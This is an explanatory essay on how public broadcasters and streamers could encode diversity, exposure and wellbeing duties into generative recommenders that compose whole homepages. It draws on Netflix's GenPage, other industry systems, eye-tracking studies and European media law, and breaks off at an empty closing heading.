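# Encoding public-interest obligations into generative recommenders that compose whole pages

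## Recommenders, pages and public service

A recommender system is software that picks, from a collection too large for anyone to browse, the items to show a particular person. It does this without needing a search query, using what the person has watched or clicked before, descriptions of the items, and circumstances such as the time of day. On a streaming service, the result is usually a homepage with themed rows of films or programmes. A generative recommender produces its recommendations as a sequence, one element after another, instead of scoring every candidate separately. The newest of these models generate a whole homepage this way.

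A public-interest obligation is a duty concerning diversity, exposure or wellbeing that a service has beyond meeting demand. The law imposes some of these duties, mostly on public service broadcasters such as the BBC in Britain and ZDF in Germany, and services adopt others voluntarily. Encoding a duty means putting it into a form that a model can learn from, or that software can enforce and people can check. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the recommender works. Most large recommenders work in stages.

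### Three stages and one homepage

Picture a viewer who opens a public broadcaster's streaming service on a weekday evening. The catalogue holds 20,000 programmes, the screen has room for three rows of five, and the viewer's recent history is mostly comedy. (The viewer and the numbers are invented. The procedure is the common one, as set out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a synthesis by academics and industry practitioners.)

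Candidate generation comes first. A fast, crude filter cuts the 20,000 programmes to a few hundred that might suit this viewer at this hour. Ranking follows: a second model gives each of those candidates a score, typically a weighted sum of predictions such as

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(finish) + w₃ · P(save for later) + other signals

Each P is the estimated probability that this viewer will respond to this programme in the way named, and the weights w set how much each response counts. The third stage, re-ranking, compares the leading candidates with each other. Suppose twelve of the fifteen highest-scoring programmes are comedies. A re-ranking rule might cap comedies at six of the fifteen visible places. Six comedies would then drop out, and a history documentary ranked sixteenth could get in.

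A ranker that scores each programme alone cannot account for diversity, because diversity is a property of a set. This partly explains why broadcasters have normally applied their value rules at the end of the pipeline. At the BBC, the most common method has been to reorder the candidates or remove some of them after scoring.

*Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), a study of public broadcasters by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, lists the rules in one such system, the recommender behind the audio app BBC Sounds, as they stood in summer 2021. Some depended on the listener, such as those that filtered out programmes the person had already heard and local radio they had never played. Others applied to everybody and narrowed the pool of items the system could recommend by excluding old items, unavailable items, and certain stations and genres. Another rule limited each series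 to one episode. Some rules therefore took effect before the last stage, but none changed what the ranking model learned to predict.

### Engagement

The recommender learns to predict engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* defines engagement as behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a service and that people take as a sign of value to the user, the platform or someone else. Examples include clicks, plays, viewing time and return visits.

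Services optimise for engagement because the data are abundant and because doing so keeps people using the service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pooled public evidence with the experience of staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, since the ordinary feeds also used quality signals and other factors. Both feeds were also single lists of posts, and the size of the effect may not be the same for a page of television programmes.

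A recommender that gets more clicks can also retain fewer users. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, it reported fewer clicks in the short run but better retention. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding further signals, such as quality scores and surveys about single items, can raise retention further. Even a company with no public duties therefore has reasons to optimise for more than clicks.

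Behaviour is only a clue to what people value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or give in to the temptation to keep watching.

However, public broadcasters cannot simply disregard engagement, because a service that must reach everyone fails if hardly anyone uses it, and their audiences have been moving to commercial rivals for years. *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people at the BBC and at VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders. Interviewees at both organisations said that viewers now expect the personalisation they know from commercial streaming.

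### Why a page is not a long list

So far we have treated the homepage as a list of fifteen programmes split into three rows, but Netflix's engineers found early on that how the rows fit together also matters. In *Learning a Personalized Homepage*, Alvino and Basilico (2015) describe a page that for a long time followed a fixed template, which began with Continue Watching, then Top Picks, then Popular on Netflix, then five genre rows. The obvious improvement was to score every possible row for each member and show the best ones in order. But when rows are scored independently, a viewer who loves comedy gets separate rows of late-night, family, romantic and action comedies, which are each sound choices but make the page repetitive.

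One remedy is to build the page a row at a time, choosing the best row and then rescoring the rest against what is already on the page. The second comedy row now loses points for resembling the first. This method is still greedy, meaning that it takes the best available row at each step, and a good second row can rule out a better page overall. Ideally a system would score entire pages and choose the best, but ten rows drawn in order from 10,000 candidates make about 10⁴⁰ possible pages, even before programmes are chosen to fill them. Alvino and Basilico considered direct optimisation computationally prohibitive.

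Rows affect each other by competing for attention as well as through similarity. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Netflix's current work, uses the term "stopping power" for how strongly a row or title holds people and ends their browsing. A Continue Watching row near the top has a lot of stopping power because people resume a series they had started and don't scroll further. A documentary row beneath it is therefore worth less to the viewer and to the documentary makers than the same row beneath one with less stopping power.

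Eye-tracking gives some idea of how much a film's position affects whether people look at it. Two research groups analysed the same recordings of 87 people choosing films from 30 mock streaming screens, each with ten genre rows of fifteen films, five of them visible at a time. *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) reports that people mostly began at the top left, moved down far more often than up, seldom skipped a row and often looked back and forth between the top two rows. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) reports that the first film of the top row drew at least one look on 91% of screens, compared with 57% for the first film of the sixth row.

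The row a film appears in seems to affect whether people click it, even once they have looked at it. When people had looked at the second film in a row, they clicked it 3.9% of the time in the top row and 1.3% in the sixth. The experiment spread the genres evenly over the row positions, so taste for a genre should not explain the gap. But everyone saw the same thirty screens, so particular films may account for part of it, and the difference was statistically clear in only two of the five columns that Kang and colleagues tested.

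Netflix's case for rows was that a meaningful name lets people judge a whole group at a glance and skip it or explore it. Surprisingly, de Leon-Martinez and colleagues found that people looked at the top row's title on only 26% of screens, though they allow that some may have read it in their peripheral vision. If titles do as little as this suggests, a broadcaster that adds a row called "Documentaries" has done less than it thinks, because the row will attract viewers mainly through its first few posters, and only if it sits high enough on the page. These findings come from one laboratory dataset collected on desktop computers, with pages laid out by researchers, not a generative model.

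### The remit and the closed catalogue

Public service media are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the public, traditionally by informing, educating and entertaining it. Most are publicly funded. A broadcaster's remit is the text that sets out what it must do. The BBC's remit is a Royal Charter, which requires it, among other things, to serve all audiences and to reflect the communities of all the United Kingdom's nations and regions. In *Personalization@ZDF*, a talk on the German broadcaster's recommenders, Grün (2023) summarises ZDF's remit as education, information, advice and entertainment, with objective reporting, diversity of opinion and a balanced offering. The European Broadcasting Union, to which such broadcasters belong, summarises their common ground in six values: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation.

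One could argue that a broadcaster meets all this before any recommender runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes open recommending, which draws on whatever users upload, as on YouTube; curated recommending, which draws on material the service has approved but mostly not made, as on Netflix; and closed recommending, which draws on material the service produced or commissioned. Every public broadcaster it surveyed had a closed catalogue, in which editors have checked each programme. The recommender therefore has no hate speech to filter out or anonymous rumours to demote, which removes a large part of what worries people about recommenders elsewhere.

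Much of a public-service remit concerns the offering as a whole, so having good individual programmes is not enough to meet it. The BBC's guidelines treat impartiality as something to achieve across its output and over a suitable period, not necessarily within each programme. Suppose the catalogue holds ten good programmes on farming policy, some following farmers, some consumers and some conservationists. If the ones about farmers get the most clicks, a recommender can show those to nearly everybody. Each recommendation would be unobjectionable, but few people would be shown the balanced range of programmes that the commissioners paid for.

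By 2023, automatic recommendations generated half of the viewing that began on ZDF's start page, according to Grün, who described the goal as "mostly complete automation and personalization" in keeping with the broadcaster's remit. In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that editors still controlled the vast majority of what European public broadcasters displayed, while recommenders filled small sections. It found only one organisation, NPO in the Netherlands, that aimed for a fully algorithmic homepage. Broadcasters' experience of applying their duties to recommenders therefore comes mostly from single rows.

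### Diversity, exposure, wellbeing

Diversity duties concern the range of what a person is offered or watches. VRT's duty is unusually explicit, as its contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens people's tastes. In British policy, by contrast, Iordache and colleagues found no specific requirements about algorithms. To show progress, VRT devised a "taste score", which rises as a person's viewing spreads more widely over a fixed set of categories, mainly genres. The score doubled between September and December 2022 among users who began with low scores. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the algorithm, because editors were also broadening the offering by hand, and users selected for low scores will tend to score higher later anyway.

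Some who must meet this duty also think it can make it harder to keep an audience. A market research adviser at VRT told the interviewers that a commercial company could just "give you more of the same and know you will be watching". But the two goals don't always conflict. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) report that when ARD, another German public broadcaster, compared several conventional recommenders in a live test, a simple method based on similarity between items did best on measures of both engagement and public value.

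Exposure duties concern the programmes and their makers. Exposure is the share of attention that an item, a category or a provider can expect, given its position on the page. At ZDF, by Grün's figures, the automatic systems recommended, and people used, about 20% of the catalogue every day. The rest depended on editors, search or luck to be seen. It is hard to judge whether 20% is good without knowing how much of the catalogue people would have found through editors alone. The figure also gives a programme in the ninth row the same weight as one at the top left, although the eye-tracking results suggest that the two receive very different amounts of attention.

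Wellbeing is the least settled of the three, and it is not named among the European Broadcasting Union's six values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes a hard case in which a service could infer from someone's behaviour that they have an eating disorder, but the person keeps asking for videos about dieting. If research shows that such videos harm people with eating disorders, should the recommender withhold them? Engagement data cannot settle this, because every click is evidence for recommending more dieting videos. There is little agreement on how to define wellbeing, it is hard to measure in a running service, and the outcomes that matter may take months or years to appear. Most research on the subject concerns social media, and few of those studies separate the recommender's effect from the effects of other activity on the platform.

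In a staged system, an engineer who wants to honour duties of diversity, exposure or wellbeing at least knows where to start, for example by capping the number of comedies in the third stage or keeping an item out of the pool. GenPage, the Netflix model, replaces these stages with a single network that composes the page row by row and title by title. In its live test, the mix of titles displayed shifted in ways its makers had not aimed for. What happens to those duties when there are no separate stages?

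## How a single model generates a page

According to InfoQ's *How Netflix Built GenPage* (2026), before GenPage Netflix generated and ranked candidates again for every row and for every title within a row, then laid out the page in a final stage. GenPage instead works like the language models behind chatbots, which read a prompt and produce a reply piece by piece. Its prompt is a coded description of the viewer and the moment, which the viewer neither types nor sees, and its reply is a homepage.

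### The prompt

Language models read and generate tokens, which in a chatbot are mostly words and fragments of words. Netflix built its own vocabulary of tokens for GenPage. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who watched *Orange Is the New Black* for 50 minutes 30 days ago. An English sentence saying this takes 16 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5, while GenPage uses four: the title, the kind of action, a range for how long ago it happened and a range for how long it lasted.

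The prompt lists many such actions. Some are clear signs of interest, such as playing a film or giving it a thumbs-up, and others are weaker, such as opening a details page. Other tokens give the profile's language and type, the time of day, the day of the week and the device. A record of everything Netflix has ever shown the person would make the prompt too long, so engineers condense it into a hand-designed summary. A service with exposure duties would need to examine that summary closely, because it holds most of the information available to the model about programmes that the service offered and the viewer ignored.

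### Two rows, token by token

On the page itself, every row is one token and every item is one token, in layout order: left to right, top to bottom. Take once more the viewer who watches mostly comedy, and shrink the page to two rows of three. With made-up programmes, the finished page could be these eight tokens:

Continue Watching → *Flatmates* → *Harbour Police* → *The Interns* → Documentaries → *Roman Roads* → *Deep Water* → *Age of Steam*

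The model chooses the first token using only the prompt. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and software rules out those that cannot come first, since a page has to start with a row. Continue Watching scores highest among the remaining tokens because the viewer stopped *Flatmates* halfway through last night. That token is added to the sequence, and the model runs again to produce the first programme, then again for the second.

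At the fifth token, the first row is full and the model has to start a new one. A Comedies row would suit this viewer, but the model's scores depend on what is already on the page, which includes two sitcoms. If viewers with similar histories and first rows tended to respond better to a change at this point, Documentaries can score higher than Comedies.

In symbols, with y₁ to y₈ standing for the eight tokens:

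P(page | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) · P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) · … · P(y₈ | prompt, y₁, …, y₇)

Each factor depends on everything earlier in the sequence and on nothing later. The choice of *Roman Roads* therefore depends on the sitcoms above it, but the model chose those sitcoms without regard to *Roman Roads* and never goes back to revise them.

The formula describes the model after its first stage of training. For the version that Netflix tested live, a second stage turned the scores into estimates of the engagement each token would bring by itself. That version can skip a second comedy row because of what is already on the page. But the second stage does not teach it to hold something back in the first row to improve the third, so the problem with building a page greedily remains.

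Turning a grid into a sequence also loses some of its geometry. As the undated lecture slides *Part IV.b* point out, a plain list of 18 items doesn't show which ones share a row. The slides therefore add a row number and a column number to each item's representation. GenPage's row tokens supply part of this information by marking where each row begins.

Generating long rows one item at a time is slow, so GenPage generates only the first few items of a row in sequence. The model then scores all the other eligible items in a single pass and fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring ones. These later items depend on the start of the row but not on each other, so most of a long row is a conventional ranked list. If seven programmes about Rome score well, all seven can appear. A diversity duty that covers whole rows would need a separate rule for the ranked part.

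GenPage often generates a few rows at a time and adds more as the viewer scrolls. Each new request includes the rows generated so far and the viewer's latest actions on them. In the live test, these actions quickly changed later recommendations, and their influence faded after a day or two. A broadcaster that wants at least two documentary rows among the first ten therefore has to count them across several requests, and a viewer who scrolls past the first documentary row may make the second less likely.

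### Learning from old pages

The network is a decoder-only transformer, the same general design as most chatbots' models. "Decoder-only" means it processes a sequence in one direction, so each prediction can draw on any earlier token. The version in the first live tests had about 200 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Netflix kept it this small so that pages would load quickly. Netflix also trained the network from scratch instead of starting from a model that had already learned English.

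In pretraining, the first stage of training, Netflix takes pages that viewers responded to well on its live service and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Given the prompt and the first four tokens of the example above, the network should assign a high probability to Documentaries. Over many pages, it learns which rows suit which viewers and what belongs in them. Pretraining made the final model more accurate in an offline comparison that used pairs of titles, one that a viewer had responded to well and one that they had not. The model put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 9% when Netflix skipped pretraining. Wang and colleagues say they rarely see a gain this large from a single change to a mature system.

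Pretraining mostly teaches the network to imitate the existing homepage, including patterns that nobody meant to keep. Imitation could suit a public broadcaster at first. If its editors have spent years putting documentaries near the top, the network will tend to put them there too. A page can qualify as a good training example because of one popular sitcom, even if viewers ignored the documentary row underneath, and the network still learns to put documentaries there.

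I would not expect this inheritance to last.

Once GenPage runs the homepage, it generates the pages used in its next round of training. Wang and colleagues warn that repeating this cycle can make a model degenerate. The second stage, post-training, moves the network away from imitation and towards pages with a higher reward, which Netflix computes from engagement.

Netflix periodically repeats the full training on a long span of past data. Between these runs, it updates the model every day by continuing post-training from the previous day's version on the latest day's data. It mixes in a sample of older data so that the network does not lose what it learned before. Any check of the pages therefore applies to a version of the model that will be updated the next day.

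### Programmes nobody has watched yet

A new programme has no engagement records for the network to use in placing it, so Netflix supplies other information in two ways. It puts details of new or time-sensitive items, such as a live event in progress, directly into the prompt. It also gives each item a representation that does not depend entirely on viewing data.

The network represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats tokens with similar embeddings similarly. GenPage combines two embeddings for each item, one based on how people have used it and the other on its synopsis, cast, transcript, genre and video. A new documentary about Roman roads therefore starts with an embedding close to those of older programmes on similar subjects. During training, a known item's token is occasionally replaced with a generic fallback token, so the network learns to recommend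 from content alone. New rows start from a fallback token too, and Netflix adds new rows and items to the vocabulary each day.

A good representation does not guarantee an item a place on the page. Post-training marks down items that Netflix has rarely shown. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mild preference for popularity that stops noisy scores from pushing niche titles up. A new regional documentary could therefore start at a disadvantage, even if its embedding captures its subject well.

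### Themes first, products second

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, generates its pages in the opposite order. Hasani, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations*, distinguish "bottoms-up" generation, which produces the items and then organises them, from "top-down" generation, which produces themes and then looks for items to fit. They chose the top-down approach because Instacart has tens of millions of products in a catalogue that changes often, and because a model that generates products directly is hard to hold to many different page requirements. Their system works in four steps:

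1. A large language model reads a customer's purchase history and household preferences and writes an ordered list of themes, one for each section of the page. One example is "Flavor builders for weeknight meals".
2. A second model chooses keywords for each theme. They come from a list of 300,000 terms, which a similarity search first narrows to the relevant ones.
3. The keywords retrieve products. Filters remove themes that nearly repeat each other and sections whose products do not match the title.
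4. Instacart's existing ranking models put the sections and products in their final order.

Instacart stores the themes and keywords in advance, so customers do not wait for a language model. In a live test on hundreds of thousands of users, the system raised the number of products added to carts per page view by 2.7%.

The cascade is much easier to inspect than GenPage because its intermediate outputs are ordinary words. A broadcaster's editor could read the themes, strike some out or insist on a local history row. The cascade also ends with a ranking stage, where a cap on comedies would still work. But a varied set of themes does little for exposure if the ranker puts the unfamiliar ones at the bottom. Hasani and colleagues list other weaknesses: a poor theme spoils everything that follows from it, narrow keywords can leave a section short of products, and a model fine-tuned on examples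 may overuse the most frequent themes at the expense of niche interests.

The delivery company DoorDash has built two similar systems. *When GenAI Meets Personalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the one for its homepage, where a language model writes row titles for each customer, replacing a library of about 300 rows. Three other language models check every title, and any one of them can block it. A search then finds matching restaurants, and the existing ranker orders them. *Offline LLMs, Online Personalization* (Ji, Saboo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates rows for the pages of individual shops, again in advance. In one example, a DoorDash employee with two cats saw the row "Best Sellers" at a pet shop before the change and "Cat Dry Food" after it. This helps customers shop, but a broadcaster that generated rows from past viewing in the same way would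 narrow the range of programmes on its pages unless it told the model to do otherwise.

### Other systems that use one model

Many systems called generative recommenders don't generate whole pages. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), the model usually only supplies candidates, typically hundreds, to a separate ranker. A broadcaster that adopted such a model could keep its re-ranking rules unchanged.

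*TubiFM* (Salle, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a single language model with about a billion parameters that the streaming service Tubi uses to rank titles, rows or search results, depending on how the prompt ends. Like GenPage, it has one token per title. But it scores all the candidates in one pass and does not compose the page, so its second choice does not depend on its first. Any variety across the page has to come from another part of the system.

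Tencent's *HiGR* (2025) generates its recommendations together, as a single list without rows. The model first plans the whole list and then fills in the items. *TGR* (2026), a later Tencent report, puts its audience at hundreds of millions of users across several platforms. *HiGR* represents each item as a code of several tokens, and similar items have codes that begin the same way. These codes suit very large catalogues but make rules harder to enforce. With one token per item, software can block a programme by blocking its token, but with these codes it has to keep track of partly generated items.

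Disney+ still uses a ranking model for its homepage instead of generating the page. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that simpler designs consistently outperformed the more complex ones tried, both offline and in production. Of these systems, only GenPage generates the rows and their items as one sequence. The discussion below of duties on generated pages therefore relies heavily on one company's design.

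### Where a duty can enter

The main loss for anyone encoding public-interest obligations is the re-ranking stage. GenPage never produces a scored list of candidates for the whole page, so there is no list to rearrange to enforce a cap on comedies. Software could still replace a comedy after generation, but the model chose everything below it to fit a page containing that comedy.

The main gain is that training can take account of how the parts of a page affect each other. Qiu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization*, show one way to do this at Meta. Their model fills a page one item at a time. During training, they try several candidates at each position, let the model complete the page after each one, and score the complete pages. The probability of each candidate then changes according to the rule

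new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Q(a) / τ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of the pages that follow from choosing a, and τ sets how cautious the change is. Suppose the model would choose a comedy 70% of the time and a documentary 30% of the time. If pages with the comedy score 1.0, pages with the documentary score 1.5 and τ is 0.5, the documentary's probability rises to about 54%. This happens even if the documentary itself attracts fewer clicks, provided that the page as a whole scores better.

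The method beat the other generators that Qiu and colleagues tested on two public datasets and one of Meta's own. A trained model scored the pages in those tests, but the method also came closest to the best possible page on an artificial problem where that page was known. Every page was a flat list drawn from a given pool of candidates, so the results apply to pages with rows only by analogy.

Developers can still build a public-interest duty into a system like GenPage at four points: the prompt, the training data, the reward and decoding (the step-by-step choice of tokens).

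A broadcaster could add a token to the prompt to indicate, for example, that a viewer has seen no news this week. GenPage cannot follow instructions as a chatbot can, so the token will put more news on the page only if training has linked it to pages with more news. During GenPage's development, richer prompts cut its offline error in predicting engagement by about 6.9%, while increasing its size from 120 million to 900 million parameters cut that error by about 1.3%, though the two experiments are not strictly comparable. These results don't show whether a prompt can increase the amount of news.

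Training data can show the model more directly what a good page looks like. In *PageLLM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a language model on product lists in which no category may fill more than 40% of the places. They also teach it to prefer these lists to versions crowded with items from one category. Their "page" is a single ranked list, but a broadcaster could similarly train only on past homepages that met its duties. The model would then tend to produce pages that meet them, though later training for engagement could weaken that tendency.

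The reward determines what that later training optimizes. GenPage's reward for a page is the sum of the rewards for the items the viewer saw, each based on what the viewer did with it. A documentary adds no extra reward for making the page more balanced. To change this, the broadcaster has to express balance as a number and decide how much engagement it is worth.

Software can enforce a rule strictly during decoding by blocking any token that would break it. In Netflix's live test, the existing system enforced many of the rules before decoding, by drawing up the lists of eligible rows and titles from which GenPage chose. Restrictions like those at BBC Sounds, which remove old or unavailable items before any scoring, could therefore stay much as they are.

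## Identifying the obligations that apply

A service needs to identify its duties before deciding whether to work on the prompt, the training data, the reward or decoding. Those duties depend mainly on who chose the programmes and whether a state has given the service a public mandate. Netflix and YouTube can both fill a television screen with rows of video, but EU law treats them differently because Netflix chooses its catalogue, while YouTube carries what its users upload. The laws below do not mention generated pages, but they cover them because they regulate what a service shows, whatever software arranges it.

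### Public broadcasters

In Germany, the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement between the sixteen federal states, sets the rules for ARD, ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio. Older literature cites its recommender clause as § 30(4), but the clause is now in § 30f(2) of the version in force since 1 December 2025, the *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2025). Under the clause, recommender systems should still allow an open process of opinion formation and a broad discourse, but that discourse should now also serve the common good. The clause is part of the rules for a technical platform that the three broadcasters must build together.

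Two other provisions matter more for a whole page. Under § 26(1), people should be able to see the full breadth of the remit on the "first level of selection" of the broadcasters' own portals, which presumably means the start page. The remit covers culture, education, information and advice, plus entertainment that suits a public broadcaster. Under § 30(4), the broadcasters should also use this level to recommend and link to content from other portals.

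A broadcaster that only replaces the software behind its homepage probably needs no special approval. The treaty requires its approval procedure only for new services and substantial changes, such as a new overall orientation of the content. Even if a page generator changed the service that much, the broadcaster could run it without the procedure for six months with a limited number of users.

Enforcement is mild. Viewers and producers gain no individual rights from § 26(1) or § 30(4). Every two years, an independent Media Council of six experts evaluates whether the broadcasters fulfil their remit. If it finds shortcomings, the broadcasters must consider possible measures, and the Council assesses their response in its next report.

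RTBF, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Belgium, publishes its management contract with its government for 2023 to 2027. Under point 37, RTBF's algorithm must favour the discovery of varied, high-quality content, with priority for news, culture and education, rather than draw users towards content that arouses strong emotions. It must do so without diverting users from what they find interesting. *Empfehlungsalgorithmen und Öffentlich-rechtliche Medien*, a white paper for Luxembourg by Börnchen, Mein and Pause (2025), summarises this more strongly, as a demand for an algorithm that prevents emotional polarisation. But the duty concerns what the algorithm promotes, and RTBF does not have to show that its viewers became less polarised.

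The contract is more specific about procedure. RTBF must evaluate its algorithm every year, publish the report without its trade secrets and give the full version to the regulator, the CSA. One indicator requires figures on how much prominence the algorithm gives to news, culture and education, and to authors and artists from French-speaking Belgium. RTBF's streaming service, Auvio, can also carry other publishers' programmes, and RTBF must guarantee that viewers can see and find them. RTBF would therefore have to ensure that a generated Auvio homepage gives other publishers exposure as well as giving viewers variety.

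At a parliamentary hearing before the contract, Descampe (2022), of the university UCLouvain, called for regular public audits of such algorithms. A yearly evaluation by RTBF itself is weaker than that. The CSA gives its own opinion on whether RTBF has met its contract, but bases it on RTBF's annual activity report (CSA, *RTBF*, 2023). The Gouvernement de la Communauté française (2025) approved a first amendment to the contract in July 2025, so anyone applying point 37 now should read the contract and the amendment together.

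Luxembourg's duty is shorter. The public radio station 100,7 has a funding convention with the state for 2024 to 2030, according to State Media Monitor's *Média de service public 100,7*. Börnchen and colleagues quote its clause requiring recommenders to reflect public service values, encourage discovery and not hold back "pluralisme réceptionné", roughly the pluralism that reaches the audience. A varied catalogue therefore does not satisfy the clause if the recommender leads each listener to the same narrow part of it.

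Britain has no comparable clause. The BBC's Royal Charter, which expires at the end of 2027, sets five public purposes, and the media regulator Ofcom turns these into conditions in the BBC's Operating Licence. Since April 2023, the licence has covered online services such as iPlayer and Sounds much more fully. Some conditions set quotas of broadcast hours, and others concern how easily people can find certain kinds of content online. The BBC decides how its recommender contributes to meeting these conditions.

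### Streamers, television sets and social platforms

For a subscription streamer in the EU, the main legislation is the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, last revised in 2018. Article 13 requires on-demand video services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and give those works prominence. It covers broadcasters' own players as well as Netflix and Disney+, and exempts services with a small audience or turnover.

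The 30% applies only to the catalogue. A streamer with 20,000 titles needs 6,000 European ones, and could meet the quota while generating pages that show none of them. The duty of prominence narrows this gap, but the directive sets no figure for it. The preamble to the 2018 revision suggests several ways to comply, including a section for European works that viewers can reach from the homepage, a search option for such works, or a minimum share among the titles a service promotes. Only a minimum share would do much to constrain a page generator, and each member state decides whether to require one. A streamer generally follows the law of the state where it is established. The rules may also change soon, because the European Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and propose revisions where appropriate.

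Article 7a lets member states require prominence for services of general interest, such as public broadcasters. This duty typically falls on companies that control access to several services, such as television manufacturers and cable operators. Germany's rules are in § 84 of its treaty, which covers findability in user interfaces. A manufacturer that generated a television's home screen from many services' programmes would have to follow such rules. ZDF's own portal benefits from these rules without having to follow them, because the treaty's definition of a media platform excludes collections for which public broadcasters alone are responsible.

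The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store material uploaded by their users and distribute it to the public. This includes YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, but not Netflix or a broadcaster's player, as long as they show only what they have selected. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions.

Under the Act, "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have extra obligations. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. They must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their design, which include harm to civic discourse and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. This duty began to apply in August 2023, according to epicenter.works' *DSA*, a briefing for the European Commission. The Act is one of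 the few laws that connect recommenders with wellbeing. Independent auditors must check compliance every year.

Amazon went to court to have its shop removed from the list of very large platforms. It invoked the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, equal treatment and freedom of expression. The EU's General Court (2025) dismissed the case in November 2025.

### Quotas, options and aims

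Whether anyone can check a duty on a generated page depends on how it is worded. The main duties, ordered roughly from the most to the least precise, are these:

| Duty | Who owes it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% European works | Video services that choose their catalogue | Count the titles in the catalogue |
| A recommender option without profiling | Very large online platforms | Check that the option exists and works |
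| Recommendations from other portals on the first level | ARD, ZDF, Deutschlandradio | Look for them on the page |
| Full breadth of the remit on the first level | ARD, ZDF, Deutschlandradio | Count categories, once someone has defined them |
| Prominence for European works | Video services that choose their catalogue | Depends on national rules |
| Discovery of varied content | RTBF, Radio 100,7 | Open aim, though RTBF must report figures |
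| Reduction of systemic risks | Very large online platforms | Open aim, with a compulsory assessment |
| Open opinion formation and broad discourse | ARD, ZDF, Deutschlandradio | Open aim |

Quotas and duties to offer an option are both easy to test, but a quota may have little to do with the page, and an option changes nothing for people who never use it. In *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, Cooper and Chapman argue that the Digital Services Act will achieve its purpose only if regulators go beyond disclosure and default settings and influence how platforms design and assess recommenders over time.

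Of these obligations, the German duty to show the full breadth of the remit fits page generation most closely, but testing for it takes a lot of interpretation. The invented two-row page has two sitcoms and a crime series under Continue Watching and three documentaries below. It contains entertainment, education and perhaps information, but no advice, and it contains culture only if a film about Roman roads counts.

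It is unclear whether this page breaks the rule, because the treaty does not specify whether each viewer's page must show the full breadth or only the portal as a whole. It also does not specify whether a ninth row, which loads only if the viewer scrolls down, belongs to the first level of selection. If a broadcaster applies the rule to the first six rows of every page, software can check that those rows include at least one programme from each of the five categories. Another broadcaster might apply the rule to the portal and put five entries in the navigation menu. Both readings seem defensible, but only the first affects what the generator puts on the page.

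### The ZDF-Compass

Measuring an open aim requires choosing indicators for it. ZDF has tried this for its entire remit with the ZDF-Compass, a system for measuring the broadcaster's performance. In *A Compass to Navigate the Audience* (2025), Riemann studied the system's development through nine documents and seven interviews in early 2024, mostly with ZDF managers. ZDF developed it mainly because an earlier version of the treaty had begun to require regular reports on the quantity and quality of what the broadcasters offer.

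The Compass has four concentric circles:

1. Usage includes viewing time, reach (the number of people who saw any of the content) and market share. ZDF treats it as a precondition for everything else.
2. Quality includes diversity, trust, accessibility and relevance to society. Some of its data come from awards, media coverage and production statistics, but much of it comes from surveys.
3. Impact concerns whether the programmes inform, educate, advise, entertain and convey culture.
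4. Acceptance concerns whether people find ZDF valuable to themselves and to society, and whether they agree to pay its €4.69 share of the monthly broadcasting fee.

The duty to inform in the remit, for example, becomes a survey score for "information", one of the five indicators in the impact circle. ZDF measures it by how far people agree with statements about reliable information, topics that matter to them, forming their own opinion and understanding the world better. An outside survey company and ZDF's own panel collect the answers.

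ZDF chose this emphasis deliberately. One interviewee spoke of the Compass's "brutal user perspective" and welcomed it because ZDF would stop comparing itself with ARD, which relies more on analysing the content. The weakness is that viewers may not be able to judge what they are asked about. A misleading programme that makes viewers feel well informed may score higher than a careful one that leaves them less certain.

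These survey scores are also hard to use in a recommender. They describe ZDF as a whole over a period of time, but a page generator needs a score that compares two possible pages for one person on one evening. The diversity indicator combines the public's impression of ZDF's programming with statistics on the people in front of and behind the camera. A viewer could truthfully call ZDF's programming diverse even if their own homepage had been filled with crime series for months. Riemann's overview of the indicators mentions algorithm audits only once, as a source of data on accessibility.

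Riemann concludes that simple usage figures still dominate because they arrive at once and cost little, whereas surveys are slow and expensive. The same reasons would favour usage figures in a recommender's reward. ZDF named viewing time and reach as the central measures within the usage circle, but it set no explicit weights between the circles. When it began to extend the Compass to individual programmes, it left out quality for the time being, partly because it lacked data. One manager expected old conversations such as "Our show didn't perform today" to continue.

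An engineer who turned the Compass into a reward would need weights that ZDF did not set. Without a decision from management, viewing time would probably dominate the reward because it is the signal with the most data.

Riemann studied the system while it was still in its pilot phase, and the interviews did not cover the editorial staff who would work with it. The law has also changed since then. Under § 26a of the current treaty, ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio must develop comparable performance figures, using criteria that include the balance and diversity of topics and opinions and the effect on opinion formation. Viewers' impressions alone will hardly be enough to produce these figures.

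### Are such duties legitimate?

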